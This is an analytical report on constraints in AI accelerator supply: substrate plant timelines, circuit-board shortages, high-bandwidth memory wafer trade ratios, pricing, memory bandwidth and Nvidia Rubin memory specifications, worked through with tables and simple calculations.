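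Prepayment removes much of the supplier's risk in building new lines, because the customer shares the loss if demand disappears. It also reserves those lines for the customers who paid. A smaller chip designer that can't prepay billions may find substrates just as hard to get in 2028 as in 2026, even though total output has grown.

### Most new plants open from 2028

Substrate plants take almost as long to build as wafer fabs. Ibiden bought the Ono site in September 2021, began construction in December 2022 and planned to start production in October 2025, according to Evertiq's *Ibiden expands IC substrate production with Ono plant* (2025). That is 34 months after construction began and 49 months after Ibiden bought the land. Nvidia's expansion there can go faster because the building already exists.

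UDN's *供不應求 日本載板大廠Ibiden啟動擴廠* and UDN's *ABF載板設備交期暴增5倍達30個月* reported Ibiden's latest plans, from 30 November.

| Supplier and site | Start of production | Size of the expansion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimicron, Taiwan | Second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 | Not published | Mynavi News |
| Kinsus, Taoyuan | Second half of 2027, full by third quarter of 2028 | More than 3.5 times current Nvidia capacity | Nvidia |
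| Ibiden, Ono, with Nvidia's money | From first quarter of 2028 | Three times the plant's current capacity | Mynavi News |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sejong | September 2028 | 4.3 trillion won | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Vietnam | June 2030 | 2.5 trillion won | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Ibiden, Ono, further equipment | From fiscal 2030 | 171.5 billion yen | UDN |
| Ibiden, up to four new plants | After 2030 | About 2 trillion yen ($12.5 billion) | UDN |

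Ibiden expects to acquire the land for two of its four plants within two years. If it gets the land in late 2028 and then takes as long to start production as it did at Ono, those two plants will start production in late 2032.

Tool deliveries may add to the delay. Some machines for making ABF substrates now take up to 30 months to arrive, compared with about six before, according to Korean media cited by UDN. The cause is a shortage of Japanese components, some of which take more than half a year to get. The UDN article also promotes an investment fund that holds circuit-board shares, so its outlook may be biased. Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced its Sejong expansion 24 months before production is due to start, so it either ordered tools well before the announcement or expects to get most of them in less than 30 months.

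Ibiden forecasts that demand will reach 3.5 times the current level by fiscal 2030, while its own capacity will only double. If Ibiden has a quarter of the market, its competitors would have to quadruple their output to fill the gap. Suppliers benefit from talk of scarcity because it encourages customers to prepay. But Samsung Electro-Mechanics also told investors that its planned expansion would not meet all its customers' demand, and Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, reported in July that the pressure would last through 2028.

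### Circuit boards run short too

Manufacturers make circuit boards from copper-clad laminate, which consists of resin and glass cloth with copper foil on the outside. AI servers need boards with many layers and glass cloth that disturbs fast signals as little as possible. Nittobo also makes this cloth, and Wang's June article lists the newer grade and low-expansion cloth as the hardest to get.

Some circuit-board orders now take up to 30 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* (2026), which summarised interviews by Nikkei Asia. It also reports that one of the largest laminate makers has an order book filling up to 2030, even though it plans to triple capacity by 2028. Board makers have had to raise engineers' pay by 20% to 30% to keep them. One PC maker said laminate costs had surged "at least 12 times since July", but a twelvefold rise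 in about three months is hard to believe, and the speaker may have meant twelve separate increases.

PC makers complained about the shortage, which suggests that AI companies are outbidding them for boards. For now, the board shortage probably raises the cost of AI servers more than it limits their number. That could change if the boards for AI servers, which only some manufacturers can make, also run short.

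### Glass cores

Intel, Samsung and Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean group SK, are working on substrates with a core of solid glass instead of resin and glass cloth. Glass stays flatter, and manufacturers can choose a composition that expands about as much as silicon when heated. A glass core could therefore support packages larger than 120 mm a side, and it would remove the need for T-glass in the core.

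A glass core would replace only the middle of the substrate. Manufacturers would still have to build wiring layers on top of it with film, most likely Ajinomoto's, and probably with the same sequence of presses, lasers and plating. A glass core therefore helps with warping and with one scarce material, but does little for the shortage of build-up capacity.

Glass is also harder to work with. It is brittle, so a small crack at the edge of a panel can spread during handling or heating and ruin expensive work. The core needs thousands of holes through it, and manufacturers have to fill each one with metal that stays attached to the smooth glass as both expand and contract. In December 2025 the Japanese company Noritake announced a silver paste for filling such holes, which it described as a step "toward practical use" of glass substrates. Substrate makers' spending suggests that they don't expect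 glass to replace conventional substrates quickly either, since Samsung Electro-Mechanics is putting 2.5 trillion won into conventional substrate lines in Vietnam that will not open until 2030.

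## Why is high-bandwidth memory so scarce?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make it from the same supply of wafers as other DRAM, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Every extra stack for an accelerator therefore leaves less memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

### How memory makers build a stack

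Like any other DRAM die, an HBM die stores data as electric charge in billions of tiny capacitors, but current also travels straight through it, along thousands of copper-filled holes called "through-silicon vias". The memory maker forms these much as TSMC does in an interposer, but grinds the wafer thinner, from 775 micrometres to perhaps 30 to 50. It then cuts out the dies and stacks them on a base die, usually bonding them with tiny solder bumps.

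The dies have to be this thin because a single flat cooler covers both the memory and the processor, which limits the stack's height. The HBM4 standard allows about 775 micrometres, so in a stack of 16 DRAM dies and a base die, each layer has about 45 micrometres, including the gap beneath it. Samsung plans to bond copper directly to copper without solder bumps, which would allow thinner dies, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung touts strong HBM4 response as AI memory race sizzles* (2026).

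Adding DRAM dies to a stack increases its capacity but also the risk of a bonding failure. Micron's HBM4 stack holds 36 GB with twelve dies and 48 GB with sixteen, or 3 GB per die, according to Blocks and Files' *Micron’s massive memory money making machine* (2026). If 99% of bonding steps succeed and one failure ruins the whole stack, 92% of 8-high stacks work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. At 98% per step, the 16-high figure drops to 72%. Each failed 16-high stack wastes up to sixteen good dies.

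### Three to four times the wafer area

The wafer cost of HBM, which the industry calls the trade ratio, depends on the size of the dies and on how many survive:

trade ratio = (HBM area per gigabyte ÷ ordinary area per gigabyte) × (ordinary yield ÷ HBM yield)

An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die of the same capacity because it needs room for copper-filled holes and for the extra circuits that let the processor read many parts of the die at once. Suppose HBM needs twice the area per gigabyte, and 60% of it is usable after manufacture, compared with 90% of ordinary DRAM. Each usable gigabyte of HBM then takes 2 × (90/60) = 3 times as much wafer area as one of ordinary DRAM. If the next generation needs 2.5 times the area at the same yields, the ratio rises to 3.75.

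Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gave a three-to-one ratio between the wafer capacity needed per bit for HBM and for DDR5, and said the ratio increases with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 a Micron executive put it at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). Chiam and colleagues estimate about three for earlier generations, nearly four for HBM4 and more for HBM4E, which is due in 2027.

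The example below moves 10,000 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, assuming that an ordinary wafer yields 3,000 GB.

| Trade ratio | Ordinary DRAM lost | HBM gained | Accelerators with 288 GB | 12 GB phones forgone per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 million GB | 10 million GB | 34,700 | 72 |
| 4 | 30 million GB | 7.5 million GB | 26,000 | 96 |

The assumed 3,000 GB per wafer affects every column except the last. At a ratio of three, the wafer capacity used for one B300's memory could have supplied memory for 72 phones, regardless of how many gigabytes a wafer yields.

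### Is HBM's share measured in wafers or gigabytes?

In September 2026, Samsung executive vice president Kim Taewoo said HBM would account for nearly 30% of DRAM makers' capacity in 2027, up from about 20%. He meant wafer capacity, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. Some later accounts, including Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, called it a share of DRAM production, which readers could easily take to mean gigabytes.

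The difference is large. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated both shares, from which one can work out the trade ratio:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers, year end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM gigabytes | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Implied trade ratio | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

For 2026 the calculation is (22 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 91) ≈ 2.9. The results are slightly below the industry's usual figure of three to four, probably because Micron compares HBM with DDR5, while TrendForce's total also includes older types of DRAM that store less per wafer. Rounding also affects the ratio, since a gigabyte share of 8.5% for 2026 would give 3.0. TrendForce reported in July that an executive at Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, also put HBM at nearly 10% of gigabytes demanded in 2026.

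If the total number of wafers stayed the same, a rise in HBM's share from 20% to 30% would leave 70 of every 100 wafers for ordinary DRAM instead of 80, a cut of 12.5%. 卜 (2026) suggested in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* that the reduction in ordinary DRAM could be two to three times the change in share, because HBM uses three times as many wafers per gigabyte. That counts the ratio twice, because a share of wafers already includes it. The argument would work only for a share of gigabytes. At a 30% share, memory makers would need about 14% more wafers in total to keep the supply of ordinary DRAM level.

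### More memory in every accelerator

Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, 3.6 times the H100's 80 GB, so Nvidia would need 3.6 times as much memory even if it sold the same number of chips. AI companies want the extra capacity because a chip running a model must store the model's parameters and a working record of each conversation in memory it can read quickly.

Rubin stays at 288 GB, so much of the 2026 growth in memory per chip comes from other designers. TrendForce expected memory on custom chips from companies such as Google to rise from 96 GB or 192 GB to 216 GB or 288 GB.

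The plans for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, have shrunk. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected it to have about four times Rubin's memory. In June, TrendForce expected 384 GB, though these forecasts may count a different number of dies as one GPU. By August, Nvidia was considering three smaller alternatives, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). The capacities below assume eight stacks per GPU, with 4 GB per HBM4E die and 3 GB per HBM4 die.

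| Option for Rubin Ultra | DRAM dies per GPU | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4E (original plan) | 96 | 384 GB |
| 8-high HBM4E | 64 | 256 GB |
| 12-high HBM4 | 96 | 288 GB |
| 8-high HBM4 | 64 | 192 GB |

With 8-high stacks, the same number of DRAM dies would equip 50% more GPUs. UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports that several other chip designers were considering the same change in September, and that TrendForce attributed their interest to scarce, expensive HBM, not to weaker demand for computing. Designers would have little reason to consider a weaker chip if they could buy all the memory they wanted. Nvidia had a second reason, because it was unclear when 12-high HBM4E would pass its tests.

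AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each of the 36 general-purpose processors in a Rubin rack was designed to have 1,536 GB, three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Chiam and colleagues. That comes to about 55,000 GB per rack, alongside 20,700 GB of HBM. If HBM takes four times as many wafers per gigabyte, the rack's HBM needs the same number of wafers as 83,000 GB of ordinary DRAM, so the processors' memory adds about two-thirds to the rack's demand for wafers. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had decided to halve this memory in its next modules because it expected low-power DRAM to remain short through 2027.

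HBM's share of wafers therefore understates how much memory AI uses. Data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That figure includes servers not used for AI.

### Why memory makers cannot catch up

Memory makers have learned to fear overbuilding. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted most of them, according to CNAS. In 2023 and 2024 the survivors were losing money on memory and cut their spending on new fabs, which cost $15 billion to $20 billion each. The industry is now short of the fabs it decided not to start then.

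In earlier decades, DRAM makers could raise output without building many new fabs because each new process fitted more data on a wafer. That has become harder because each capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably, and capacitors are already extremely tall and narrow to save space. CNAS reports that density gains have stalled over the past decade. Micron told investors in June that each new process now adds output more slowly, and that growth depends on entirely new fabs.

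Memory makers need more cleanroom space when demand grows faster than the number of gigabytes they can fit on a wafer. If demand grows 20% and a new process puts 30% more gigabytes on each wafer, a company can meet the demand in its existing cleanrooms. If the process adds only 10%, the company needs 9% more wafers and the cleanroom space to process them. Memory makers are also converting space that made flash memory, the long-term storage in phones and computers, to DRAM.

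HBM keeps getting harder to make. TrendForce expects larger HBM dies to increase the pressure on ordinary DRAM in 2027. Samsung plans to use its two newest DRAM processes for HBM5. Samsung vice president Hwang Sang-joon acknowledged that this raises costs, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성 "올해 HBM 3배 증산하고, 절반은 HBM4에 집중* (2026). A denser process can offset some of the growth in die size, but it also makes HBM5 compete with the best phone and server memory for the newest production lines.

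Better yields can raise HBM output sooner than new buildings can. Samsung planned to more than triple its HBM output in 2026. In January, *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026) reported that monthly HBM output would rise from 170,000 wafers to 250,000 by year-end, apparently referring to Samsung alone. By September, industry estimates cited by 卜 put Samsung at about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027. The later figures may be yearly averages, so the plan has not necessarily slipped by a full year. In either case, Samsung's wafer count grew much less than its planned output, so most of the increase probably came from fuller use of production lines and better yields.

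TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecast that new plants would not add substantial output until 2028. Micron expected its first Idaho fab to produce wafers in mid-2027, and Samsung's next big plant, P5, is due to start in 2028. SK hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

### When ordinary DRAM paid better

A memory maker earns more revenue from a wafer of HBM only if

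HBM price per gigabyte > trade ratio × ordinary DRAM price per gigabyte.

If HBM3E sells for the $15 per gigabyte used earlier and needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, then ordinary DRAM brings in more revenue per wafer once its price passes $5 per gigabyte. If HBM3E needs four times as much, the threshold is $3.75. HBM3E also has extra stacking and testing costs, so the thresholds for profit are lower still.

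TrendForce estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of DDR5 for servers, a type of ordinary DRAM, overtook a wafer of HBM in both revenue and profit. The three manufacturers agree HBM prices a year at a time, and Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Ordinary DRAM prices then rose steeply while HBM prices stayed fixed by contract.

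Micron's accounts are consistent with this. In the quarter that ended in May 2026, the gross margin of its phone and PC division was 87%, up from 24% a year earlier (Micron, 2026). The margin of its cloud division, which includes HBM, rose from 58% to 83%. Both divisions sell many products, so these figures don't isolate HBM, but they show that Micron no longer gave up profit by selling memory for phones.

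Engadget attributes the move towards HBM partly to its higher profit margins and says it costs about 30% more than traditional DRAM. If that premium is per gigabyte, and a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, an HBM wafer would bring in only about 43% as much revenue. A 30% premium therefore cannot explain why memory makers kept adding HBM in 2026.

Suppliers had other reasons to keep making HBM. By December 2025, Micron had already agreed the price and volume of its whole 2026 HBM supply. It also told analysts in June that, over time, it aims to hold about the same share of the HBM market as of the DRAM market. A company that skipped a generation of HBM would also risk losing its place in Nvidia's next chip, because Nvidia has to test and approve each supplier's memory. But none of these reasons leads a supplier to make more HBM than it has committed to. Chiam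 and colleagues concluded that customers who wanted extra HBM would have to pay more than the contract price, probably in the agreements for 2027.

### Phones, PCs and consoles

TrendForce put the 2026 DRAM shortfall at only 1% to 2% of demand, but the shortage is much worse for some buyers than for others. The largest AI companies can outbid everyone else and reserve supply years ahead, which leaves makers of consumer devices with less memory at higher prices.

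DRAM can account for up to 30% of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Doubling its price would therefore add up to 30% to those costs. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20% going into 2026, and Lenovo and Apple also blamed memory for price increases. Engadget found the retailer GameStop selling Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro for about $500 above its list price. Micron stopped selling memory directly to consumers in 2025.

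Analysts cited by CNAS expected PC sales to fall 11% in 2026, nearly as much as phone sales, and TrendForce expects phone and notebook sales to fall again in 2027. But according to CSIS, the electronics retailer Best Buy said its customers were still buying laptops despite the higher prices.

Weaker sales free some DRAM for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much for three sizes of cut in consumer device shipments. The last column converts the freed wafers into HBM at a ratio of three:

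| Cut in consumer shipments | DRAM freed | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Share of 2026 HBM demand it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 billion GB | 3% | 11% |
| 25% | 3.5 billion GB | 7% | 27% |
| 50% | 6.9 billion GB | 14% | 53% |

Chiam and colleagues compare, in gigabytes, the 25% cut with nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but memory makers cannot turn finished phone memory into HBM. They would have to start new wafers, which would yield about a third as many gigabytes, or a quarter with HBM4.

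The table also implies that consumer devices use about 28% of all DRAM, which fits with the 70% that CSIS gives for data centres. Chiam and colleagues consider a cut of 10% to 15% most likely and believe Samsung has already planned for one. If so, the 3% is already in the supply forecasts and will bring no further relief.

### Could Chinese memory makers help?

China's CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM maker, could ease the HBM shortage by making more ordinary DRAM, even if it sells no HBM to Nvidia. If a phone maker buys a gigabyte from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung can use the freed wafer area to make about a third of a gigabyte of HBM. Extra CXMT output equal to 1% of world DRAM demand would be about 490 million GB, based on Chiam and colleagues' totals. That would free enough wafers to make HBM for about 570,000 accelerators with 288 GB each, or 430,000 if a gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer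 area of four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM instead of three.

Samsung would not have to use the wafers that way, but extra Chinese supply would also lower the price of ordinary DRAM, which would make HBM the more profitable use of a wafer again. Jason Chen, the chief executive of the PC maker Acer, thinks cheap Chinese memory could stop prices rising in 2027, according to Engadget. Acer buys a lot of memory, so it would benefit if he is right.

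Several obstacles limit how far CXMT can fill the gap. Sanctions restrict the equipment that Chinese makers can buy, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) cites this as one reason supply bottlenecks will last for years. The Pentagon lists CXMT among companies it links to China's military. Apple has still argued for limited use of Chinese memory, and one proposal would allow it only in products sold in China, according to CSIS. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron oppose opening the American market to Chinese suppliers, which would reduce their own sales. Even with permission, car makers could not switch quickly, because they take a long time to approve new parts.

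Some of CXMT's output will also go to China's AI industry, since Huawei, which designs the country's best-known AI chips, is already a customer. Memory that CXMT sells for Chinese AI servers does not free up Samsung's wafers.

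## What limits the connection between memory and processor?

An accelerator needs fast memory as well as a lot of it. A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a prompt in one pass (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the processor fetches each of the model's parameters once and applies it to every token in the prompt. During decode, it fetches the parameters again for each new token and does little arithmetic with them. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that the model Qwen3 moves about 100 times as much data per calculation in decode as in prefill.

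Suppose a Rubin GPU runs a model that uses 160 billion parameters for each token, at one byte each. Nvidia lists Rubin's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second, as 19.2 TB/s. The GPU can therefore read the 160 GB of parameters 120 times a second, so one user gets at most 120 tokens a second. Cloud companies usually run many conversations together, because one read of the parameters serves all of them. But the GPU also has to read each conversation's own working record for every token. With 20 conversations and a 4 GB record for each, the GPU reads 240 GB to produce one token for every conversation. It can do this 80 times a second, for a total of 1,600 tokens a second.

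At two operations per parameter, those 1,600 tokens require about 500 trillion operations a second. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion for Rubin, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. That figure assumes very low-precision numbers and calculations that the chip can skip, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, doubling the processor's calculating speed would not produce more tokens here.

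The mismatch has grown because chip designers increased computing speed faster than memory. Li and colleagues calculate that computing speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between Nvidia's 2017 V100 and the Blackwell generation. Meanwhile, the arithmetic needed per token stopped growing because newer models use only some of their parameters for each token.

### More lines or faster lines

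A stack's bandwidth depends on how many data lines it has and how fast each one runs:

bandwidth per stack (GB/s) = data lines × speed per line (Gb/s) ÷ 8

The division by eight converts bits to bytes. HBM3E has 1,024 lines, and its fastest versions run at 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s per line, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). HBM4 doubles the number of lines to 2,048. JEDEC's industry standard specifies up to 8 Gb/s per line, but all three suppliers aimed higher. The HBM4E row below uses the speed that HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026) gives for Samsung's product.

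| Memory | Lines | Speed per line | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E at 9.6 Gb/s | 1,024 | 9.6 Gb/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| HBM4 at about 11 Gb/s | 2,048 | 11 Gb/s | 2.8 TB/s |
| HBM4, Samsung's regular speed | 2,048 | 11.7 Gb/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| HBM4, Samsung's top speed | 2,048 | 13 Gb/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| HBM4E, Samsung | 2,048 | 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s |

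The third row matches the samples described in Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), which delivered over 2.8 TB/s at more than 11 Gb/s. Samsung (2026) advertised "a maximum of 3.3" TB/s for its HBM4, which its stacks reach only at their top speed of 13 Gb/s.

Running each line faster and adding more lines both increase bandwidth, but both have drawbacks. At 8 Gb/s, each bit lasts 125 trillionths of a second, and at 11.7 Gb/s only about 85, so small timing errors and electrical noise corrupt more signals. Extra lines use more power, produce more heat and need more wiring in the interposer.

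AMD gave its MI455X accelerator a wider memory connection, with twelve HBM4 stacks providing 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth. Each line needs to run at only about 7.6 Gb/s, below the HBM4 standard. Nvidia's Rubin has eight stacks and needs about 9.4 Gb/s per line to reach 19.2 TB/s. AMD can therefore use memory that is too slow for Rubin, but each MI455X needs 432 GB instead of 288 GB, so the same supply of memory equips a third fewer accelerators.

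### Who makes the base die

The processor communicates with a memory stack through the stack's base die. HBM4's doubled interface requires many fast circuits in a small area, but DRAM processes suit dense storage more than fast circuits. Logic processes, which foundries use for processors, are better suited to such circuits, which then use less power. According to TrendForce, SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E but chose TSMC's logic process for HBM4. In April, SK hynix (2026) exhibited an HBM4 stack with a base die from TSMC.

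| Supplier | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC | TSMC |
| Samsung | Samsung's own foundry, 4-nanometre | Samsung's own foundry, 4-nanometre |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC |

Micron plans to start large-scale production of HBM4E in 2027, beginning with a standard version, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). Micron will also offer base dies tailored to individual customers, which should earn higher margins.

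Samsung may lose its independence from TSMC, its main foundry competitor, and have to buy base dies from it. Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that Nvidia has designed a custom type of HBM and requires a base die made on TSMC's N3 process. A single base die would save Nvidia work, since it could test one design instead of three. The article also mentions doubts that TSMC could make enough of the dies, though Samsung would benefit if such doubts persuaded Nvidia to let it make them too.

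A rough estimate suggests that the doubts are reasonable. A wafer holds about 500 base dies of 11 mm by 11 mm. If 450 of them work, they supply 56 GPUs with eight stacks each. At the die size and yield used earlier for the B300, a wafer of processor dies supplies 18 GPUs. Moving the base dies to N3 would therefore add about a third to the N3 wafers that each GPU needs. The increase could be smaller, because TSMC also plans to move the memory controllers, which schedule reads and writes, from the processor into the base die. That would shrink the processor die or free room on it for other circuits.

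### Passing the buyer's tests

A memory maker cannot sell a new stack in volume until the buyer has approved it, a process called qualification. The supplier sends samples, and the buyer tests their speed, heat and reliability, including inside its own package. Buyers are strict because one bad stack can ruin a package. An industry official quoted in Newswav's *SK hynix fuels AI race with HBM4E sample delivery* stressed that samples come before both qualification and volume production.

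These steps take months. Samsung began shipping HBM4E samples in May, and its 12-high stack reportedly passed Nvidia's tests in late September, though Samsung has not confirmed this. SK hynix delivered its HBM4E samples in the second quarter and was still qualifying them in late October, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행*. Even the simpler 8-high HBM4 stack takes time. Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of it to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

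### Nvidia asked for more than the standard

Nvidia repeatedly raised Rubin's bandwidth target and then cut it. The history comes from TechRadar, and the last column is calculated from the formula for eight stacks.

| Date | Rubin's memory bandwidth | Speed needed per line |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gb/s |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
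| September 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

Nvidia asked its suppliers for faster memory than the GPU would use, presumably as a safety margin. It wanted about 11 Gb/s by late 2025 and recently cut the requirement from 11.7 to 9.6 Gb/s, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

A higher speed requirement shrinks supply because finished stacks vary in speed. If a factory's stacks have normally distributed top speeds, with an average of 11 Gb/s and a standard deviation of 1 Gb/s, nearly all of them reach the JEDEC standard of 8 Gb/s and 92% reach 9.6, but only 24% reach 11.7. Cutting the requirement from 11.7 to 9.6 would almost quadruple the number of stacks Nvidia could use. Customers such as AMD can still use the slower stacks, so a strict requirement reduces Nvidia's supply much more than the world's.

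Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that memory makers were struggling to reach about 11 Gb/s at acceptable yields. TrendForce had warned in September 2025 that Nvidia might drop the faster memory or split Rubin into different versions if suppliers could not deliver enough. Nvidia gave no reason for cutting the memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in 2026. It lowered the speed of the links between GPUs at the same time, reportedly because the signals were unreliable, so a problem on Nvidia's side could also explain the memory change. A shortage of fast stacks still seems the most likely explanation, since it fits the earlier warnings and Nvidia's plans for smaller memory stacks. In the example above, the cut lowers the GPU's output from about 1,830 tokens a second to 1,600.

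Nvidia cut memory bandwidth more deeply on its standard eight-GPU Rubin server, from 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s. Each GPU gets about 16 TB/s of bandwidth and 250 GB of memory. TechRadar suggests that Nvidia either uses eight smaller stacks at just under 8 Gb/s or disables one of eight normal stacks. Either method would let Nvidia sell GPUs with memory that doesn't meet the full specification.

### How the suppliers fared in 2026

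SK hynix seems to have supplied most of Rubin's memory. Comptoir Hardware's *Samsung optimise sa HBM4E pendant que NVIDIA revoit ses ambitions* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis expected SK hynix to provide 70% and Samsung 30%, but called the rumours about suppliers contradictory. In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) said HBM4 shipments "began in earnest". The company raised its yield target and expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter.

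Samsung's position is harder to establish. In February it announced mass production of HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s and said it had needed no redesign, although TrendForce had reported in January that Nvidia's demands had led all three suppliers to redesign. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said all three had qualified and were in production (钟, 2026, *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*). A month later, Samsung reportedly still had no volume order from Nvidia and had sold it only paid samples (Wang, 2026, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*). Both accounts can be true, because a qualified supplier can compete for orders but is not guaranteed any. Bernstein estimates that Samsung led HBM revenue in the third quarter, which suggests that it received large orders over the summer, from Nvidia or from others such as AMD.

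Sources disagreed most about Micron. In February, SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of Micron's share of Rubin memory to zero, and in March Chiam and colleagues still described the company as behind. But Micron said the same month that its 12-high HBM4 was in high-volume production, and Huang named it among the qualified suppliers in June. Micron may have caught up in the meantime, or SemiAnalysis may have been too pessimistic. Micron had already sold its 2026 supply, so a small share of Nvidia's orders would not have left its production lines idle.

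### The chips on ordinary memory modules

General-purpose processors in servers mostly use DRAM on plug-in modules. Each module holds so many DRAM chips that it would be difficult to send clean signals from the processor directly to all of them at high speed. Server modules therefore carry a chip called a registering clock driver, which relays commands from the processor to the DRAM. Newer modules called MRDIMMs add data buffers that combine the output of two groups of DRAM chips, so the module can send data faster than either group alone.

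The main suppliers of these interface chips are Montage Technology of China, Renesas of Japan and Rambus of the United States. With so few suppliers, the chips could become a chokepoint, but there is little sign that they limit production now. Memory makers attribute the shortage of server memory to too few DRAM wafers and fabs. A DRAM shortage also reduces the number of modules companies can build, which lowers demand for interface chips.

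Memory modules are far too slow to replace HBM. A DDR5 module with 64 data lines running at 6.4 Gb/s each moves 51 GB a second. A single HBM4 stack running at 11 Gb/s per line moves as much data as 55 of these modules.

### Designs that need less HBM

The switch to 8-high stacks, which Nvidia and others were considering, need not reduce bandwidth, because the number of data lines does not depend on how many DRAM dies sit above the base die. SK hynix confirmed on its October earnings call that customers were making the change, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将“大幅增加*. An 8-high HBM4E stack with 4 GB dies holds 32 GB, only 11% less than the 36 GB of a 12-high HBM4 stack. But 96 DRAM dies make twelve 8-high stacks instead of eight 12-high ones, so memory makers need 50% more base dies. Removing whole stacks reduces bandwidth as well as capacity. Nvidia has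 considered doing this for Rubin Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

Changes to the model can help without new hardware. Li and colleagues report that a compression method in DeepSeek's models shrinks the working record of a conversation to as little as a tenth of its size. At that size, the 20 records in the earlier example would take 8 GB instead of 80 GB, and the GPU's output would rise from 1,600 tokens a second to almost 2,300. Longer conversations would offset some of that gain.

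Low-power DRAM, the kind in phones, uses less wafer area than HBM but moves data more slowly. Each CPU in a Rubin rack reads its low-power memory at 1.2 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At that speed, reading 1.5 TB takes 1.25 seconds, while a Rubin GPU can read all its HBM in 15 milliseconds. The slower memory therefore works best for data that the GPU doesn't need for every token, such as the records of paused conversations.

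Li and colleagues propose a design in which several GPUs share a large pool of low-power memory through a new connecting chip. Each GPU keeps a small amount of fast local memory, and special circuits copy data into it from the pool just before the GPU needs it. In their simulations, four GPUs with such a pool matched or beat eight Nvidia H200s, and the design reduced local memory by up to 93%.

Moving 93% of an accelerator's HBM into the pool would save 62% to 70% of the wafer area, because HBM takes three to four times the wafer area per gigabyte of the DRAM that would replace it. These results are simulated for a connecting chip that nobody has built, and the design works only if its links to the pool run about as fast as HBM. The GPUs would still need very high bandwidth, but they would get it through the links instead of from stacks beside the processor.

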